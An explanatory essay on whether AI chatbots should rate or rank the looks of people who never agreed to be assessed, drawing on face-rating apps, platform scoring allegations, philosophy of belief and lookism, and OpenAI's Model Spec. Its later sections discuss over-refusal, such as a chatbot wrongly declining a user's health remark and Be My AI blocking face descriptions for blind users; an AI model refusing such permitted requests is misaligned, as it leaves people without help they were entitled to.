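# Should AI systems score people who never agreed to be assessed?

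## What it means for an AI to score someone who did not ask

People increasingly ask AI models to judge other people. A user uploads a photograph, a message thread or a piece of work and asks for a mark out of ten, a grade or a ranking. The person being judged usually never finds out. Companies that build these models have to choose whether a model should give the score, decline, or decide case by case.

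A pupil might upload a class photo to a chatbot and ask it to rank the 30 classmates in it by looks. The chatbot needs only the photo and the request, because it runs on a multimodal model, an AI model that takes images as well as text. The pupil is the asker, and the model produces the answer under rules that its developer chose. Each of the 30 classmates is a scored person, meaning someone a score is about who is not the user and did not agree to be assessed.

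The asker gets some amusement, and perhaps the end of an argument or something to post in a group chat. The developer gets a satisfied user. The pupils in a ranked class photo gain nothing. Kelly Gough, a clinical psychologist and director of the Australian Psychological Society, has accused self-rating apps of "monetising insecurity", but users of those apps at least choose to be rated. The pupil in thirtieth place cannot decline, ask what the criteria were or send a better picture, and may hear of the ranking only once it has gone round the school. The psychologist Dawn Branley-Bell, whose warnings appear in The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026), argues that a number makes this worse, because a "4" from an AI looks like a finding, while listeners can take a classmate's "unattractive" as one person's opinion. She also warns that people could use such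 scores to demean or control others, though nobody has yet documented this.

### Scores, descriptions and exams

An evaluative score is a number, grade or rank that rates how good or bad a person is in some respect. "Brown hair, smiling, second row" is a description. Descriptions can also use numbers. *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* (West, Thiemt and colleagues, 2024) found that Instagram's app runs a vision model on images that users pick for its short videos and assigns each image 512 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each concept on a list that includes "beard" and "eyewear". A high number for "beard" means that the image probably contains a beard, not that the beard looks good. "The plainest girl in the back row" is an evaluative score even though it contains no digits, because it ranks her last in that row for looks.

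The line between describing people and scoring them is not always clear. A list of classmates from thinnest to heaviest is, on its face, a description, but in most schools it would work as a ranking of looks. Whether a request amounts to scoring depends as much on what the asker will do with the list as on the adjective used.

An exam also produces an evaluative score, and pupils seldom have much choice about sitting one. But they know that it is coming and what it covers, a named person or board is responsible for the mark, and they can usually contest it. None of this is true of the class-photo ranking. A teacher who marks an essay with an AI model's help, under a scheme the class has seen, is running an assessment. But if a classmate uploads the same essay and asks how stupid its writer is, the classmate is requesting a score of someone who did not agree to one.

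A person is identifiable if someone who sees the score can pick them out by name, face or context, so identifiability depends on the audience. When a user shares scores for a class photo in a group chat, the user and everyone in the chat can name each child, even if the model or a stranger abroad would recognise none of them. Cropping out the school's name therefore does little to hide who the children are. A written description such as "my flatmate who works nights" also identifies someone to the rest of the flat, though not to strangers.

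A rating places one person on a scale, while a ranking orders several people. A model rating 30 pupils' looks could give them all an 8, but a model ranking them has to put someone last, and its ranking implies a judgment about who looks better in each of the 435 possible pairs (30 × 29 / 2). Anyone can sort ratings into a ranking, apart from ties, so a chatbot that declines to rank the class but rates every pupil has still supplied a ranking. Raising everyone's score equally doesn't change the order, so it doesn't help the pupil at the bottom. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges* that general chatbots score faces too high but order them rather well.

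### Three routes to a score

Asking a general chatbot to rate the faces in the class photo is the most direct route to a score. The chatbot can do this because it can do many things with an image, though nobody built it to rate faces. Teenagers already ask chatbots to rate their own photos, often enough that CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, published an interview on why they do it. Submitting someone else's photo takes no extra effort. Refusal, meaning that the model declines all or part of what the user asked, is also realistic on this route, because the model handles thousands of other kinds of requests and its developer loses little by turning some rating requests away.

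A dedicated face-rating app sells scores, so it would have nothing left to sell if it refused to rate faces. FaceAnalysis' *Free AI Face Analysis Test & Face Score* uses a model trained on thousands of photos that 60 people had rated, and it returns a mark from 1 to 10. Its makers caution that the mark is "not an objective measure of a person" and suggest that users compare photos of themselves. But their upload instructions concern lighting, pose and filters, and a good photo of a neighbour would meet them. Another app, LooksMaxxing, accepts a new selfie or any picture from the phone's gallery.

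Scoring is least visible inside a platform's own ranking system, where a company scores its users and lets the score influence whose posts or profiles others see. Here the company requests the score. The users chose to join the platform, but joining is not the same as agreeing to have their faces assessed. The technical means exist. *Facial Attractiveness Prediction in Live Streaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a project of Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presents 10,000 face images from a live-streaming platform with 200,000 attractiveness ratings, an average of 20 per face, for building models that predict such ratings. It lists content recommendation as one application.

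Evidence that a large platform treats its users this way is patchier, and most of it concerns TikTok. The Intercept's *Invisible Censorship* revealed in 2020 that TikTok had instructed moderators, in internal documents, to suppress posts by users they deemed too ugly, poor or disabled, which amounts to a hidden score assigned by people. Kentucky went further in a 2024 lawsuit. According to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), an internal report had found a high volume of "not attractive subjects" in the main feed, and Kentucky's investigators concluded that TikTok then changed its algorithm to favour people it considered beautiful. TikTok's spokesperson replied, in WBHM's *Kentucky Tiktok suit says company considered using KY creators*, that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. Even if Kentucky is right, TikTok could have made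 that change using human labels or a rough proxy for beauty, so the allegation does not establish that a model scored anyone's face.

West and colleagues found that TikTok estimates the age and sex of whoever is in front of the camera whenever the camera is on, even with no filter selected. They reported no attractiveness score. In November 2026, however, the software engineer Ayo Omolewa announced that he had extracted TikTok models that do score attractiveness. He said they gave lower scores to darker skin and older faces in his tests. 24 Horas' *La herramienta que te dice qué tan atractivo podrías ser* (2026) notes that TikTok has not confirmed that the models exist. Omolewa has put his versions on a public web page where visitors can upload a photo and have the face rated.

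People outside a company can seldom confirm whether it is secretly scoring them. Users of the dating app Hinge came to believe that it held back their matches because of a secret attractiveness score. *Hinge’s CEO insists the app doesn’t have an ‘attractiveness score’* (Ventresca, 2024) reports the chief executive's denial, which a user who gets few matches has no way to test.

### From Facemash to Omoggle

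Ranking people without asking them is older than the AI models that now do it. In 2003 Mark Zuckerberg, then a Harvard student, built Facemash from photographs that, according to Fortune (2025), he got by hacking into the university's online student directories. The site showed visitors two random students, asked which was "hotter", and compiled the answers into a ranking. Privacy International's *Facemash* traces this format to the popular website Am I Hot or Not. The Harvard Crimson counted 450 visitors in the first four hours, by which time Zuckerberg's internet connection had failed. He then had to answer to the university's Administrative Board for breaching security, copyright and privacy.

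Facemash needed a break-in to get the pictures and a crowd to judge them, and the crowd's traffic exposed the site within an evening. The pupil with the class photo can get a complete ranking from an AI in private, without a break-in or a crowd, and no administrator will see unusual traffic.

Later sites rated character instead of looks. PersonRatings, which opened in 2008, let anyone comment on anyone else without registering, and closed within the year. Unvarnished followed in 2010 and met similar criticism for its anonymous posts. Fortune (2015) recalled both when two founders announced Peeple, an app that the press quickly named "Yelp for people" after the site for reviewing restaurants and shops. DW's *People-rating app 'Peeple' goes live* describes the original plan, which let a user create a profile for anyone whose phone number or social media name they had, and then review that person.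 The Open University contrasted this with the dating app Lulu, where users could rate only people who had also joined. Peeple's founders said they wanted to help people choose a roommate, a house cleaner or a date, and someone about to hand over their keys has a better reason to want a score than a bored pupil does.

By the time Peeple launched in March 2016, its founders had agreed to require consent. Fortune (2016) reported that only account holders could be reviewed and that they chose which reviews became public. This protected the people being reviewed but made the app much less useful, since a bad roommate could stay off Peeple or publish only the praise. The same trade-off arises whenever someone asks for a score to help them make a real decision about another person, because a score is less useful to them if its subject can veto it.

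The current wave of scoring returned to faces. It grew out of "looksmaxxing", the effort to look as attractive as possible. *Of 'Chads', 'Sub5s' and 'Mogging'* (Gerlsbeck Premet, 2026) traces looksmaxxing from incel forums (communities of men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate) in the early 2010s to TikTok a decade later. Apps such as Umax turned it into a product. Users photograph their own faces and receive scores and a list of things to fix. The developers of an app listed as Umax AI advertise "an objective score based on symmetry, masculinity, and the PSL Scale", a scale from looksmaxxing forums. *A Looksmaxxing App Promised I Could Be Hot in 90 Days* (Austria, 2026), an opinion piece for MedPage Today, gives an estimate of 200,000 Umax downloads in one month. Austria, a nurse, tried Umax and two rivals and found that none meaningfully checked a user's age. Umax is mainly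 used for self-scoring, so the user has at least asked to be scored, although a 15-year-old's request is weak evidence of informed agreement.

Omoggle, a website that drew wide attention in 2026, pairs strangers at random on video and has an AI judge their looks, as the cyber security expert Rebekah Nijsen explained to the Australian radio station Juice 107.3. People stream these contests on Twitch and Kick, where viewers can mock the loser. The site is nominally for adults, but Nijsen said in Life FM's *AI Determines “Who’s The Fairest of Them All”* that visitors get in by clicking to confirm that they are over 18, and that children as young as 12 are caught up in the comparison and mockery.

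Both people in an Omoggle contest have turned on a camera, but the imitations do not require even that. In a project log titled *Mogged*, a coder describes wanting to prove to an acquaintance how ugly he was. The acquaintance refused to enter an Omoggle match, so the coder built a version that scores uploaded photos. The log lists "privacy first" among the design criteria, but this means only that the photo never leaves the device, not that the person in it has agreed to be scored. *Mog Omegle in 2026* promotes a commercial imitation that accepts pictures of any two people, offers "Scientific" and "Roast" modes, and produces a score card for sharing.

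### Three answers to the class-photo request

One view is that a model should refuse by default to score identifiable people who have not agreed to it, because they bear any harm and have no chance to object. The opposing view is that a model should answer, because people normally form and seek opinions about each other, and declining harmless requests (known as over-refusal) fails users and protects nobody. A third view is that the model should decide based on who is being scored, on what, and for whom. It might refuse to score the people in a class photo but help a tenant assess a prospective roommate.

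This disagreement is largely about values, but much of it also depends on facts. The case for refusing is strongest if appearance comparison harms adolescents, and it depends heavily on whether scored pupils have to find out to be harmed. The case for answering depends on whether the score is useful, and therefore on what it measures. That case is stronger if a pupil who is refused will just use a face-rating app instead. Deciding by context works only if a model can tell, from one photo and one sentence, roughly how old the people are and what the asker intends. All three positions also depend on whether developers can discover such harms before they release a model, and on how far children's design codes and data protection law already determine what developers can do.

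## The case that models should refuse

The argument for refusing is that when a chatbot ranks a class by looks, it goes beyond the photograph and makes a new claim about each pupil for someone else to read. The claim can lower a pupil's standing among classmates, or the pupil's opinion of themselves. The pupil has not agreed to it and usually does not know about it, so they cannot dispute it. The person asking loses very little by going without the score. If all of this is true, a model should decline by default, and anyone who wants a score of another person should have to show why their case is an exception.

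People who accept that conclusion may have different complaints. Some object to the harm a score does. Others think that ranking people by looks is disrespectful even if those people never find out. Still others object that some scores rate traits a face does not reveal, such as honesty or intelligence. These complaints lead to different rules. If the problem is harm, a ranking that the asker reads once and deletes may be acceptable, but deleting it does not make it any less disrespectful. And if a face does not reveal a trait, a model should not score anyone on it, even people who ask to be scored.

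### How far the harm complaint reaches

Andrew Mason, a political philosopher at the University of Warwick, argues in *What's wrong with everyday lookism?* (2021) that everyday acts of commenting on and judging other people's appearance are wrongful when they demean someone or when they have unjust consequences, "whether singly or cumulatively". Cumulative effects matter for AI models because a million ratings of pupils could help to make looks count for more in every school, even if each rating does almost nothing by itself. *The Neglected Harms of Beauty* makes the related point that as more people take up beauty practices, the minimum standard rises for those who never wanted to take part.

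A score can harm someone who never learns of it. If a ranking leads classmates to exclude the pupil ranked thirtieth, that pupil is worse off without knowing why. But the mere possibility that a score will lower someone's standing is a weak reason to refuse, because almost any remark could do the same. Even praise for a new haircut can imply that the old one looked worse. Refusal is justified only if the harm is reasonably likely or serious, which studies of teenagers could help establish. The harm also depends on what the asker does next, which can't be known when the model answers.

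### Can an unseen score wrong someone?

The philosopher Rima Basu defends the idea that people can wrong one another in thought alone, which philosophers call doxastic wronging. *Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder, 2018) gives the example of a recovering drinker who stays sober at a party but comes home with wine on one sleeve because a colleague spilled a glass. The drinker's partner smells it and concludes that the drinking has started again. Even if the partner says and does nothing, the drinker may feel owed an apology. Basu and Schroeder hold that we owe people apologies exactly when we have wronged them, so if a belief can call for an apology, it can wrong someone.

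Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, identifies three features of the wrongs people commit by believing something about someone. They are done to a particular person, they lie in the belief itself rather than its consequences, and they depend on what is believed about that person. In her example, from the television series *Grace and Frankie*, Grace reveals in an interview that she thinks one daughter has ruined the family company and the other is not the smart one. When she offers to apologise for saying so, one of them replies that the problem is that she believed it.

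A second case, which Basu takes from the philosopher Hilde Lindemann, is closer to the class photo. A doctor refers to a patient as "a plant" and tells a medical student to keep the plant watered. Basu holds that this wrongs the patient, even though she probably cannot understand it, because it places her outside the human community. Basu's reason is that people depend on one another for self-respect, and that who we are consists partly in the stories others hold about us. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, likewise start from our expectations about how other people think of us and judge us. On this view, a pupil ranked last has a complaint against every classmate who believes the ranking, even if the pupil never hears of it.

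Accuracy may not be a defence either. Basu suggests that a true belief can violate someone's privacy, as when a person searches for someone's name and learns what a harasser has published about them, though she says she is not confident such cases exist. She argues more firmly in *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (2018) that a belief can wrong the person it is about even when an unjust world supplies good evidence for it.

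When a model produces the score, it is harder to say who holds the belief. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, propose that AI systems have beliefs, or at least states that work like beliefs, because they reason and act as if certain things were true. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted one. Ma and Valton disagree about whether the score alone wronged Borden. One finds it very intuitive that it did, while the other does not if nobody ever acted on the score or made it known.

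In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, David Enoch and Levi Spectre reject the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone. They accept that the examples have intuitive force but trace the wrong to things connected with the belief, such as a racist attitude, a failure to hear someone out, or the decision to voice the thought. They also raise a problem about degrees of confidence. Suppose the drinker's partner never concludes that the drinking has resumed, but goes from 10% to 80% confident that it has. The drinker seems to have much the same complaint. Basu and Schroeder, however, explain the wrong partly by saying that high moral stakes raise the amount of evidence needed to believe something outright. That explanation does not easily extend to degrees of confidence, since it would be odd to forbid someone from becoming more suspicious when the evidence supports it. Many AI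 scores, including estimates of the risk of reoffending, are also matters of degree.

The case for refusing can survive even if Enoch and Spectre are right, because they allow that moral rules govern acts. Asking a chatbot to rank people is an act, and so is a company's supplying the ranking through its product. Without Basu's argument, a defender of refusal can no longer object to an attractiveness score that sits unread in a platform's database. But a chatbot's answer always has at least one reader, so the question becomes whether giving that reader a verdict on someone's looks is disrespectful.

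### When judging looks is disrespectful

Mason (2025), in *Bodily Appearance, Respect for Persons, and Protecting the Vulnerable*, argues that rating someone's looks is often not disrespectful. He takes respecting people to mean giving due weight to their equal moral status. A manager who thinks one employee's skills are more valuable than another's does not treat the second as a lesser human being, and Mason sees no reason why comparing faces should be different in principle. His argument is a problem for anyone who wants to ban all ratings of looks in the name of respect, especially since he thinks many comments on appearance are wrong.

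Mason's objection depends on the kind of society in which people make the comparison. He borrows tests from the philosopher Carina Fourie for when differences in esteem become differences in how much people seem to matter. They include whether people express low esteem in humiliating ways, whether the trait is tied to membership of a disadvantaged group, whether a few hierarchies dominate, and whether a low place in one affects the rest of a person's life. Judgments of appearance meet several of these tests. People call others ugly or fat to humiliate them, and appearance affects how people fare in education, employment and the courts. Mason concludes that, in societies like ours, treating someone's appearance as unacceptable normally means treating them as morally inferior. He allows exceptions, such as a worried friend who recommends surgery to someone whose facial disfigurement draws constant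 staring.

Ranking 30 classmates for a group chat has most of the features that concern Mason. It puts everyone on one scale for a trait that matters a lot at that age, and the whole chat sees who comes last. Asking whether a jacket suits one's brother has almost none of these features, although he has not agreed to be assessed either.

Mason also argues from harm, and he is stricter about children than about adults. He thinks adults should generally treat one another's appearance as good enough as it is. For children and adolescents, at school and at home, he suggests promoting a norm against commenting on each other's looks at all, except to celebrate what is unusual or interesting about them. Such a simple norm is easy to teach, and children are more vulnerable to remarks they take as negative. He admits that this restraint has drawbacks, because people enjoy beauty and, as the philosopher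 Heather Widdows has stressed, talking about looks helps friends, especially women, to bond. But a chatbot that declines to rank a class by looks takes away very little of this, since the pupils can still talk to each other.

Mason adds that it is hard to predict how a comment on someone's looks will affect them unless one knows them very well. A model given one photograph has no other information about the pupils. This supports following a fixed rule rather than guessing who would be hurt, at least where the people in the picture seem young.

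### What a face cannot show

Physiognomy is the practice of judging people's inner characteristics from their appearance. The Swiss theologian Johann Kaspar Lavater popularised it in the eighteenth century, and phrenologists later applied it to the shape of the skull. Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computer vision has brought it back. They define physiognomic AI as software that uses people's physical or behavioural characteristics to infer their body composition, protected class status (such as race or gender), perceived character, capabilities or future social outcomes, or to rank people by them. One of their examples is HireVue, whose automated job interviews included facial analysis until the company announced in January 2021 that it would stop.

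Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson argue that such inferences cannot work and would be unjust even if they did. Bowyer, King and colleagues support the first point in the case of crime. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, they argue that poor experimental design explains the apparent success of programs said to recognise criminals by their faces, and that any such program is bound to fail. Consumer face-reading apps usually give more flattering results. A writer for McGill University who photographed himself for one was told that his broad jawline meant he commits long term.

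This complaint fits some requests much better than others. "Which of my classmates looks least intelligent?" is a clear request for physiognomy. A list from thinnest to heaviest also falls under the definition, as a hierarchy of body composition. "Who is the best-looking?" is less clear, because it asks only about appearance and not about a hidden trait. A rating of looks comes closer to physiognomy when its seller calls it objective, as Umax AI's developers do, because that presents a matter of taste as a fact about the face.

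Stark and Hutson want lawmakers to start by rejecting physiognomic AI outright as oppressive and unjust. They then propose three legal routes to that end:

- Consumer protection law would treat it as unfair and deceptive in itself. Otherwise, they argue, regulators would have to disprove the claims made for each product one at a time.
- Biometric privacy laws would add it to their lists of banned practices. Their model is an Illinois statute that already forbids companies to profit from a person's biometric identifiers.
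- Civil rights law would keep it out of places open to the public, such as hotels, restaurants and theatres.

Stark and Hutson expressly reject notice, consent, opt-outs and human review as remedies. They point out that if officials measured skulls with calipers, giving each official a supervisor would not make the practice acceptable. This puts them at odds with the argument from consent. Someone who objects only because the classmates never agreed would see nothing wrong with a user uploading their own face to a rating app, but Stark and Hutson would still object if the app read character from the face.

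Stark and Hutson reject the claim that more data will improve the systems, because no amount of data can make character visible in a face. In reply to the hope that software will be less biased than people, they note that phrenologists hoped for the same thing. They defend the breadth of their definition less convincingly. Because it covers inferring protected class status, it would seem to include a chatbot that tells a blind user that a photo shows an elderly woman and a small boy. They concede that critics will accuse them of lumping benign technologies with harmful ones, but they dismiss assistive uses in a sentence or two, which is not an adequate answer to the blind user. Their case is much stronger against scores for honesty, intelligence or criminality than against everything their definition covers.

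### A friend's verdict and a machine's

Pupils ranked each other's looks long before chatbots, so defenders of refusal must explain why a machine's ranking is more worrying than a friend's. One reason is Branley-Bell's point that a number from an AI looks like a finding. Stark and Hutson cite a warning that passing human prejudice through an algorithm can make it appear objectively justified. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots spreading rumours raise new risks* notes that developers design chatbots to appear trustworthy, which makes their negative remarks about people more credible.

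A friend who ranks classmates gets bored, embarrassed or worried about being found out, but a chatbot that will rank one class will rank every class in the school, and do it again the next day with new photographs. Mason's point about cumulative effects is strongest here. The chatbot's answer is also in writing and easy to forward, while a friend's spoken remark is mostly forgotten.

Krueger and Osler (2025) argue in *AI gossip* that chatbots can gossip in the full sense of the word. Gossip requires a speaker, a listener and an absent third party, and often involves a negative evaluation rather than a neutral fact, according to the summary of their view in Vice's *AI Chatbots Are Sharing Rumors About Real People and There's No Oversight*. Their main example is the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose. After he wrote about how emotionally manipulative chatbots can be, chatbots began describing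 his writing as sensational and calling him unscrupulous, according to the University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*. People tend to stop passing on a rumour once it sounds implausible, but Krueger and Osler worry that there is no such check on rumours passing from one chatbot to another.

In some ways, a friend's low opinion is worse than a machine's. It can hurt because it comes from a friend, and Basu's account rests on relationships that nobody in the class photo has with a chatbot. Classmates may also laugh off an AI's "4" as a toy's output. The claim that people take a machine's score more seriously is plausible, but it is a prediction that could be tested by showing people the same score from both sources.

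### Reviews, references and journalism

The premise about consent is hard to defend as a general rule, because people routinely judge one another without permission. Passengers judge drivers, parents judge their children's partners, and everyone at a meeting judges the speaker. The philosopher Kate Manne, whom Mason quotes, grants that people are entitled to opinions about her body, but she reserves the right to think badly of them for it, especially if they voice those opinions unasked. Limiting the rule to written judgments would still forbid a one-star review of a plumber, a frank reference for a job applicant and a newspaper's verdict on a minister's record. A plumber who could veto reviews would allow only the good ones, and Peeple lost much of its use in this way once its founders required consent.

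Calling the judgment gossip does not settle the matter either. Greenslade-Yeats, who reviewed 184 academic articles on gossip, compares two junior employees complaining about an overbearing manager with two managers quietly discussing an underperforming employee. Both conversations fit the traditional definitions, but people tend to regard only the first as gossip.

The best reply is that these practices have other features that stand in for consent. The plumber offers a service to the public, and the next customer has money at stake. An applicant usually chooses the referee. A minister holds power over the newspaper's readers, and the paper has an editor who must answer for mistakes. In each case the judgment concerns something the person did in a role they took on, somebody needs it to make a decision, and a known author is accountable for it. The class-photo ranking has none of these features.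 Students in a class photo have not taken on a role that gives anyone reason to assess their faces. The theory of contextual integrity develops this idea into a test of whether a use of information suits the setting it came from.

This reply works, but it replaces the general rule with a weaker one, under which a model should treat lack of consent as a reason to look for some other justification and refuse only if it finds none. The premise that the asker loses little must also be narrowed. A pupil who wants to amuse a group chat loses little if the model refuses. But someone who pastes in a partner's messages and asks whether the behaviour is controlling is also asking for an evaluation of an identifiable person who has not agreed, and a refusal could leave the asker without help when they badly need it.

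To spare people who would get low scores for their looks, a model has to withhold high scores too. Mason's duty for adults leaves room for compliments, but giving only the kind scores does not work. If a chatbot gives scores of 7 and above and declines the rest, pupils will soon learn that a refusal means a score below 7.

The arguments for refusal support a narrower, two-part rule. First, a model should decline to rate or rank the looks of identifiable people without their consent. The case for this is strongest when they appear to be children or adolescents, and weaker for adults, especially those, such as film stars, whose looks are already publicly discussed. Second, a model should decline to infer character, intelligence or criminality from anyone's face, including the user's own, because consent does not make the inference any sounder. People's conduct and work are so often scored without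 their consent that its absence alone does not justify refusing to score them.

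## The case that models should answer

A woman about to go on a first date shows her sister the man's photo and asks her to rate him out of ten. The sister gives him a seven. He never agreed to be assessed, yet few people would think either woman had wronged him. People who think models should answer see no reason for a chatbot to treat her question differently.

People who think models should answer argue that a rating of someone's looks is an opinion, and that adults are free to form opinions about other people and to ask for them. If a woman asks a chatbot to rate a man's looks and keeps the answer to herself, he is no worse off. A refusal treats her as a suspect, and she may take it as a polite way of calling him ugly.

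### Whose opinion a chatbot gives

Calling a rating an opinion makes it sound modest, and American courts have treated some ratings as opinions. The sister's seven is clearly her own view, and the woman knows her sister's taste well enough to allow for it. A chatbot's seven is harder to interpret. If it reflects only the chatbot's own taste, the woman has little reason to want it. If it estimates how most people would rate the man, it may be useful to her, but it is then a factual claim about other people's opinions and could be wrong. A defender of answering can accept this and have the model reply that many people would probably find him good-looking. That is more honest than a bare number, though a low estimate of everyone's opinion might hurt the man more than one person's low rating.

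The claim that a private answer harms nobody is hard to dispute when both the asker and the person in the photo are adults. Mason denies that comparing faces is disrespectful in itself, and Enoch and Spectre deny that a belief alone can wrong anyone. If a woman asks a model to score her date's photo but treats him exactly as she would have anyway, he has little to complain about.

The answer has to stay private, however, and nobody can guarantee that. A user can post a screenshot in seconds, and the developer will probably never know. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accepts that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intentions, or what will happen to the answer. Still, users can share anything a chatbot writes, so the risk of sharing cannot justify refusal by itself. The harm that sharing would cause matters more. The man probably wouldn't mind much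 if he learned he had been rated a seven. A ranking of 30 pupils does most of its harm when it circulates, and a pupil who asks for one often intends to show it to others.

### OpenAI's commitment to intellectual freedom

The fullest statement of the outlook behind this view is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a revision that embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, however controversial the topic. Under this principle, models can discuss any idea unless they would cause significant harm to the user or others.

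The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* adds that the company prefers rules that users can override, to avoid being paternalistic. OpenAI also argued in 2026 that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone who used them. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and asking the user to justify the business first would break the rules.

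This general outlook does not endorse rating people, and OpenAI has separate rules on classifying them. The principle protects discussion of ideas, such as whether beauty standards are unfair, much more clearly than it protects scoring a particular pupil's face. It also has limits that bear on the class photo. OpenAI lists violating personal privacy alongside building a bomb as something for which a model should never give detailed instructions, and it applies extra safeguards to users under 18. Even in its most permissive example, where OpenAI generally wants a model to go along with a user who asks to be roasted, the target has volunteered, unlike a classmate in an uploaded photo.

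### What a refusal does to the asker

Research on mental health conversations supports the complaint that refusals treat people as suspects. Users interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reported that chatbots had misread their intentions as risky, which left them feeling frustrated, insulted and watched. When one user mentioned that a single drink now made them tired, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. Another wanted the chatbot to ask what a person meant before refusing. These users were talking about themselves, often about something painful, so they had more at stake than someone who wants a stranger's face rated. Their experience is a better guide to how someone worried about a controlling partner would feel if refused.

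People generally seem to find refusals only mildly annoying. The survey in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) used a five-point scale on which 3 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Participants averaged 3.35 on whether refusals were frustrating and 3.04 on whether they interrupted tasks.

Annoyance is also poor evidence that a refusal was a mistake. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several kinds of refusal with full compliance, and participants rated flat refusals far lower. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in their judgments of what the model ought to do, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. If people barely consider intent when they judge a refusal, a developer cannot tell from complaints alone which refusals were wrong. Participants minded a refusal somewhat less when it came with an explanation, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026)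 cites earlier research in which brief denials frustrated people more than replies that informed or redirected them.

Benchmarks for over-refusal do not settle the matter either, because their designers must first decide which requests are harmless. *CSR-Bench* (2026), a safety test for multimodal models, has its grader check replies to benign questions for any sign of refusal. This can show that a model refuses too many benign questions, but not whether ranking classmates is benign. The grader also counts a description of the image as an answer, so a model that responded to "rate him out of ten" by describing the man would not be marked as refusing, though the woman who asked might consider it a refusal.

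The worry that a refusal implies ugliness is partly a worry about inconsistency. If a chatbot explains that it never rates anyone's looks, the woman learns nothing about her date's face from its refusal. But if it rated her last two dates and declines to rate this one, she will wonder why.

### Blind users and the faces around them

The best-documented case of a restriction harming users involves Be My Eyes, whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. In March 2023 it began testing Be My AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe users' photos. One tester was Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive of an employment agency. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* recounts how he used it to tell the shampoo from the conditioner in a hotel bathroom. Then the app stopped describing faces and gave him a message that they had been obscured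 for privacy. Mosen felt that he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. OpenAI worried that the app could become a facial recognition tool and that it would make unsuitable comments about faces, such as assessments of gender or emotional state.

In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes told users that it shared their frustration. Without facial descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The company stressed that it was asking for basic descriptions, not the names of the people shown.

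A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) acknowledged that testers had repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, and that sighted people get the same information in any public space. By then, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 image descriptions a day. OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let the app describe faces without naming anyone. It kept a separate rule that the model should refuse to make "ungrounded inferences" about people, such as which person in a photo is more dangerous. OpenAI called that rule "a conservative approach" and hoped to relax it where the risk was low.

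Bendel (2024), who tested Be My AI, observed that such tools make blind users more independent but also make them depend on the morality of the provider, who decides which descriptions they get. The restriction on faces denied blind people information that every sighted passer-by already had, and it protected little privacy.

But these users asked for descriptions, and a model can describe a person without scoring them. For *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 visually impaired people who used Be My AI after its release. By then, the app was describing people's hair, age, gender and ethnicity. One participant was pleased to learn from a picture that her friend was East Asian. Another objected when the app called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair, and would have preferred "a woman with grey hair". Some participants distrusted the app's judgments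 about clothes and preferred to ask a sighted person.

Looks may also matter less to blind people in social settings than sighted people assume. In *Shared Privacy Concerns of the Visually Impaired and Sighted Bystanders*, Akter, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) asked 128 visually impaired people to imagine wearing camera glasses at a social gathering and to rate the usefulness of eleven kinds of information about others there, from 1 to 5. Information about behaviour, such as what someone was doing, averaged 3.78, while visual attributes averaged 2.67. Participants rated weight and ethnicity the least useful and were least comfortable receiving information about them. The list did not include attractiveness. These results are compatible with those from the Be My AI testers, who wanted to see their families and themselves as well as people they met.

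Akter and colleagues also surveyed 136 sighted people about being viewed through the glasses. Both groups feared that the AI would misjudge people. One sighted participant imagined it announcing that a 200-pound person weighed 400 pounds.

The view that models should describe people but not score them is harder to defend when the user is blind. Suppose a blind woman asks whether her date is handsome. Her sighted sister can see that at a glance, but a list of his features may tell someone blind from birth very little about it. A long description can also fail to answer the question. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users lengthy answers instead of the specific visual information they needed. If equal access is the reason for describing faces, it is also a reason to tell this woman whether most people would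 find her date attractive. It does not support ranking a class, because a sighted person does not see a ranking in a class photo.

### Work that depends on ratings

Some people rate others as part of their work. Casting directors sort through headshots, and photographers choose the frame that flatters the sitter. Psychologists need ratings of faces to study how looks affect people's lives. Mason's case against judging appearance relies partly on such research, so a ban on all ratings would obstruct the study of the unfairness that worries him. Citizens may also want a model to grade a mayor's record against campaign promises.

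A rule against rating people's looks without their consent would still allow most of these uses. Actors send in headshots to be judged, the sitter hired the photographer, and researchers can ask volunteers for permission to have their faces rated. The mayor's grade concerns conduct in office, not looks. The rule would be hard to apply because a chatbot cannot check who is asking, and a pupil can easily claim to be casting a school play. A developer could keep a cautious default in its public chatbot and let a casting company change the setting in its own product. OpenAI already lets businesses that build on its models override many of its defaults, subject to its usage policies.

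### Whether refused users go elsewhere

Defenders of answering also argue that refusal achieves little, because the user will go to a rating app with weaker safeguards. This is a serious worry because those apps have weak age checks and shareable score cards. A general chatbot could at least add context, decline to mock anyone and stop when the faces look young.

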